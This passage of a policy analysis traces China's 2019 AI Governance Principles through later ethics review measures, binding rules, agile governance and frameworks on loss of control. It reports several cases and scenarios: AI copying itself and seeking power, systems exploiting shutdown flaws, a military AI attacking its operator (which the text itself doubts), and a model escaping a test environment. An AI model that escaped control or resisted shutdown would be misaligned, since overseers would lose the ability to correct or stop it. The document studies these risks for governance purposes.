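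| Privacy | Protection when collecting, storing, processing and using data | Respect for privacy |
| No counterpart | | Inclusivity and sharing |
| No counterpart | | Open collaboration |
| No counterpart | | Agile governance |

The six matches are weak evidence of borrowing because, as Geopolitechs notes, the criteria also broadly match the OECD principles and the EU's AI Act.

A committee reviewing one project can do little about regional gaps or international cooperation, so the three omissions don't show that the drafters rejected those principles either. Some of these aims appear elsewhere in the Measures, which include support for small companies and for work on international standards.

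The criteria make some of the principles more concrete. The fifth principle leaves open who should have control, but reviewers in 2026 must ask whether users can control the system and intervene. To assess responsibility, they look for logs. But the criteria are questions without thresholds. Reviewers check whether a company discloses information "reasonably" and protects privacy "sufficiently", so two committees could disagree about the same system.

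At least one criterion, "algorithmic exploitation" (算法压榨), goes beyond the 2019 text, which does not mention working conditions. The term could describe an app that gives couriers so little time per delivery that they have to drive dangerously. The issue became prominent in 2020, when a magazine article about delivery workers caused a public outcry, as Sheehan (2024) recounts in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*.

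It is too early to know how strictly committees will apply the criteria. In May 2026, MIIT launched a pilot programme in provincial-level regions that already host national pilot zones for AI. According to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), its tasks include refining provincial rules, helping organisations set up committees, exploring how to build service centres and turning experience from reviews into technical standards. An MIIT vice-minister said in August that the work was under way in several cities, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026), but the report gives no figures for reviews or rejections.

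### The CAC's binding rules

The CAC led the drafting of binding rules on recommendation algorithms (in force since March 2022), "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated or altered content (January 2023), and generative AI services (August 2023). According to Sheehan, the term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in the recommendation rules, so they cannot cite the principles by title. But they let users turn recommendations off and ask for an explanation when an algorithm has a major impact on their interests, which resembles the rights to choose and to know in the fourth principle. The 2023 draft of the generative AI rules also echoed the principles, as it included a ban on discrimination by race or sex. However, Sheehan traces the recommendation and deep synthesis rules to more specific worries, especially the Communist Party's concern about the news app Toutiao and the spread of face-swap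 videos. MOST also did not co-sign either of those two sets of rules, which weakens the case for shared authorship.

The division between ministries helps explain this. Sheehan (2022), in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, described three approaches to governing AI. The CAC's was the strongest and most rule-based. A think tank under MIIT was developing tests and certificates for "trustworthy AI". MOST's was the lightest. It published ethical guidelines and relied on companies and researchers to supervise themselves. Sheehan thought this approach did not fit China's increasingly hands-on regulation of technology, and that this might weaken the effect of MOST's work.

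The approaches were never completely separate. In September 2021 the CAC and other bodies, including MOST, issued a three-year plan for governing algorithms. It encouraged companies to set up ethics committees, and Sheehan thought the other ministries had probably asked for references of this kind. Individual experts also worked across these boundaries. Sheehan names Xue Lan among the notable scholars in China's debates on AI governance, so Xue may have carried ideas from the principles into other rules, though there is no direct evidence that he did.

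The 2026 Measures have narrowed the gap between MOST's approach and the CAC's by making ethics committees mandatory, with deadlines and outside checks. The idea gained force partly because the lead on AI ethics moved from MOST to MIIT, though MOST still coordinates science ethics nationally.

### Still no general AI law

China had no general AI law as of early November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The State Council announced in June 2023 that it would begin preparing a draft for the legislature. Progress has been slow, and officials promised several times in 2026 to speed it up. The justice minister did so in March and a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, did so in July, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026).

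On 3 November another official from the planning agency, Wang Ruomeng, promised faster work on a "foundational, comprehensive" law. Wang also promised separate legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, along with safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin's report gives no date for a draft and does not mention the Governance Principles.

Three days later, the legislature's standing committee approved several laws, including ones on cross-border corruption and Antarctica, and ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no AI law among the measures. The existing rules arguably meet the 2017 AI plan's 2025 goal of an initial body of laws and norms. The plan's more comprehensive body is due by 2030, about four years away.

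## What does the eighth principle ask for on fast-moving and more advanced AI?

Most of the eighth principle, agile governance, is about managing risks as AI changes. Its last sentence calls for continued research on, and anticipation of (研究和预判), the potential risks of "more advanced AI" (更高级人工智能), but doesn't assign this work to anyone. Agile governance has since become a standard term in Chinese AI policy, but there is no documented link between the sentence on more advanced AI and the main Chinese texts that later addressed the same risks.

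### Early, incomplete rules

The 2019 wording on agile governance is very general. In DigiChina's translation, those developing AI should respect its "natural laws" of development, look for and resolve risks, keep improving technology and management, and apply governance principles throughout a product's life. The only word for speed outside the heading is 及时 ("promptly"), which the translation leaves out.

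Xue Lan, the committee's chairman, gave a much fuller account in June 2026 in Sinica Podcast's *Agile Governance* (2026), an interview by its host, Kaiser Kuo. Xue started from the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules for it. Regulators normally study a subject thoroughly, try to leave no gaps, and put their draft before experts and stakeholders. By the time they finish, Xue told Kuo, AI has changed. Xue argued that they should therefore give up on being comprehensive and move fast. They should also stop treating companies as enemies in a game of cat and mouse.

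Xue had set out a third element in April, at a public meeting on Capitol Hill convened by the US senator Bernie Sanders. Xue said governments should avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may work, "except for clear danger to public interests", according to the transcript in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), from Tsinghua University's I-AIIG.

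If chatbots started giving people dangerous medical advice, a ministry following the usual method might spend three years on a law for medical AI. Under Xue's method, it would publish a short interim rule within months, work with developers to filter the answers, warn a careless company before fining it, and revise the rule as the products change. Xue's own example is the CAC's interim rules on generative AI, which took effect less than nine months after the release of ChatGPT.

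The 2019 text contains none of Xue's three elements, and it even says that governance systems should be "perfected" (完善). Xue's account therefore shows what the term has come to mean, but not necessarily what the committee agreed on in 2019.

Other officials use the term differently. In China Daily's *Agility key to effective artificial intelligence governance* (2026), Wang Jiangping, a former vice-minister at MIIT, compared agile governance to putting up road signs and guardrails instead of braking. But Wang also wanted mandatory standards and continuous monitoring for high-risk uses such as autonomous driving and healthcare. Agile governance can therefore include quite strict rules, but the term is so loose that it is hard to tell when a regulator has departed from it.

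### The 2021 crackdown as a test

A regulator that doesn't have to wait for complete rules can also act with little warning, as Chinese companies found in 2021. In September that year, The China Project's *Red New Deal or Raw New Deal* (2021) counted at least 17 areas in which regulators were intervening at once. In one case, the CAC ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi days after the company listed in New York.

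The crackdown was fast, but it was hardly a partnership, and officials went well beyond nudges. The outline of Kuo's interview with Xue presents this as a choice between "failure of the model" and "agility of a different kind". Xue had stated an exception for clear danger in April, without mentioning the crackdown, and that exception would support the second answer. If officials believed Didi's handling of data endangered the public, a sudden and heavy penalty would fit his account.

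But the exception is also the weakest part of the account, because Xue gave no test for "clear danger" and named nobody outside the government who could check an official's claim that one exists. A company therefore cannot know in advance whether officials will speak to it privately or have its apps removed from the app stores. In fairness to Xue, much of the crackdown had nothing to do with AI, so it is better evidence of how Chinese regulators can behave than of how the eighth principle works.

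Agile governance also depends on being able to reverse mistakes. Xue told Sanders that regulators could act even if their rules had some gaps, because "you can update later anyway". That is reasonable for a rule on labelling AI-generated pictures, since officials can fix a weak version the following year. But a better rule would come too late for an AI system that had already copied itself to computers beyond anyone's reach, so someone has to work on dangers of that kind beforehand.

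### One sentence on more advanced AI

The principle's closing sentence asks for this kind of preparation and ends with a strong demand to "ensure" (确保) that AI always develops in a direction that benefits society. The sentence has no grammatical subject, so it does not say who is responsible for either. The committee did not name a laboratory or ministry to do the research, suggest a method, or ask for a published result. It did not define "more advanced" or set a level of capability at which developers should take extra precautions. It also did not say what should happen if the research revealed a serious danger.

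The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, released about three weeks earlier, include a more explicit clause on advanced AI. The clause, headed "Long-term Planning", encourages researchers to keep studying the dangers that augmented intelligence, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence might pose. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far surpasses them. The clause also recommends "strategic designs" to ensure that AI will always benefit society and nature.

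The eighth principle and the Beijing clause follow the same sequence, from continuing research on potential risks to ensuring that AI always benefits society. The committee replaced the three named kinds of AI with "more advanced AI", dropped the reference to nature and added one to anticipation. Zeng Yi, the lead drafter of the Beijing principles, sat on the committee, and Tsinghua and Peking universities, where two other members worked, had endorsed the Beijing text. The committee therefore probably adapted the clause, though no account of the drafting confirms it. The vaguer term may have made agreement easier, since many researchers in 2019 considered AGI too speculative for an official document. The Beijing clause doesn't commit anyone to much either, since it says only that research "should be encouraged" and also lacks a responsible body or threshold.

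The EU guidelines of April 2019 also address longer-term concerns, but in a short passage outside their seven requirements, whereas the Chinese committee included the subject in its principles. The EU expert group recommended assessing such concerns regularly because their impact could be high and their development was uncertain. In a footnote, it gave AGI and superintelligence as examples but added that many people thought them unrealistic. The OECD principles of 2019 require AI systems to be safe throughout their life cycle and encourage public investment in research, but they do not single out the risks of more advanced systems.

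### Loss of control in the AI Safety Governance Framework

China's most detailed guidance on AI escaping human control comes from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which works under the CAC. TC260 has published a non-binding version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) includes agile governance as one of its four principles, meaning that risks are tracked as they develop and the response is quickly adjusted. Its list of risks includes AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future", where a system might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans.

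This is far more specific than the 2019 sentence, but the proposed remedy was weak. TC260's table of risks and countermeasures matched this risk with emergency controls for AI in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure. Those controls might stop a faulty system in a power station, but they would do little about one that had already copied itself to servers elsewhere.

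The 2025 version treats the danger more seriously. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the drafters warned of a sudden, unexpected "leap" in intelligence and added a fifth principle on preventing loss of control. An expert explanation on the CAC's website described the new principle as a guard against risks to human survival.

The drafters also proposed more direct remedies. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points to human control at critical stages, so that people make the final decision, and to "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. Version 2.0 also includes a system for grading risks by a model's level of intelligence and the kind and scale of its use. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for this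 grading. Such a standard could eventually supply the threshold missing from the 2019 sentence.

Sheehan and Singer, however, judge that China still gives more weight to development than to risk, in both rhetoric and practice. They add that China has adopted binding rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, not out of fear of runaway AI.

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency to improve itself. It calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this improvement will go beyond what humans can anticipate and control. The framework also adds an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Separate guidelines on agents, which the CAC and other bodies had issued in May, call on developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from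 improper behaviour. The 2026 Measures add a second ethics review for some highly autonomous systems.

The yearly revisions are a good example of agile governance as Xue describes it. Li Yangchun, an official at a research institute that helped draft version 3.0, used the term in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) and described continually updating the framework alongside the technology. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng, interviewed in CCTV News' *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), called three versions in three years "small, quick steps" (小步快跑). Wen said the guidance is not law but regulators could use it as a yardstick, which gives companies a reason to follow it.

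The framework's documented origin, however, is the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese government proposal from 2023, rather than the Governance Principles. TC260 wrote version 1.0 to implement that initiative. The official announcement of version 2.0, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, gives the same origin, as does Xinhua's report on version 3.0, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

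In version 1.0, TC260 called for cooperation across disciplines, fields, regions and nations to build "broad consensus" on global governance. The seventh principle of 2019 lists the same four categories in the same order and has almost the same aim, so TC260 may have borrowed the wording from the committee, directly or through another document. But its passage on uncontrollable AI shares only a theme, and no distinctive wording, with the committee's sentence on advanced AI. Version 3.0 does include the word 预判, "anticipation", but the word is too common to prove borrowing.

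### What Xue Lan and Zeng Yi said later

The committee's members provide a more personal link. Xue was a co-author of Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, an article in the journal Science that warned of an irreversible loss of human control. Its proposals fill several of the gaps in the 2019 sentence:

- Strict requirements would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capability milestones, and relax if progress slowed.
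- Developers would have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits.
- Large technology companies and public funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

The automatic triggers would also make up for a weakness of agile governance, because officials would agree on a response before the danger appeared instead of having to improvise one within weeks. In the article, Bengio and colleagues also warned that future systems might exploit flaws in their shutdown mechanisms, which could defeat the circuit breakers that TC260 later proposed.

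Xue went further in a July 2026 interview with the party newspaper People's Daily, translated in Pekingnology's *Let's Talk It Through*. He called loss of control the most concerning of three types of AI risk, ahead of malicious use and wider effects on society, and said that humanity must keep ultimate control over AI systems. Asked whether a pause in development could work, he described a cycle in which AI keeps improving itself without human engineers, so that nobody could know how capable it might become. He said that stage "must be avoided", but did not say whether a pause could work or who should stop a laboratory from reaching that stage.

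Xue did not mention the 2019 sentence in that interview. The closest he came was in April, when he told Sanders that China had first developed "a set of governance principles" and then moved on to laws and specific regulations. He probably meant the Governance Principles. If so, his remark documents a link between them and China's step-by-step approach, but not its concern about extreme risks.

Zeng's interest in advanced AI clearly goes back to 2019. In a November 2025 lecture, described in Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All*, he compared humans facing a super AI to ants facing humans, and asked whether people who fear it had ever thought of protecting ants. He also argued that existing systems pose a substantive threat. For example, an AI told to finish a huge calculation no matter what might eliminate humans to get all the computing power.

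One of Zeng's examples is a military AI that tried to attack the officer who was stopping its mission. He presented this as a true case, but it closely resembles a story that a US Air Force colonel told in 2023 and later called a thought experiment. The example is therefore poor evidence that such an attack has happened, though the argument about badly specified goals doesn't depend on it.

### The Qiushi essay of November 2026

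On 16 November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an unusually stark warning. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing added that during an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid improvement, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. Qing gave no examples of such signs, but in August, according to The Straits Times, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

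Qing's proposals are milder than the warning. They include laws, technical monitoring, early warnings, emergency response and red lines, which the essay does not define. Because countries distrust one another, Qing suggests that they cooperate first on less sensitive matters such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This may be realistic diplomacy, but it would postpone work on the gravest danger the essay describes.

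The essay is also connected to the 2019 sentence only by theme. Qing uses the term agile governance and repeats the committee's words for abuse and malicious use, but does not name the Governance Principles. Instead, Qing cites Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference as the authority throughout. The aim is also narrower than in 2019. The committee wanted to ensure that AI always develops in a direction that benefits society, while Qing, like Xi, wants AI always to remain under human control.
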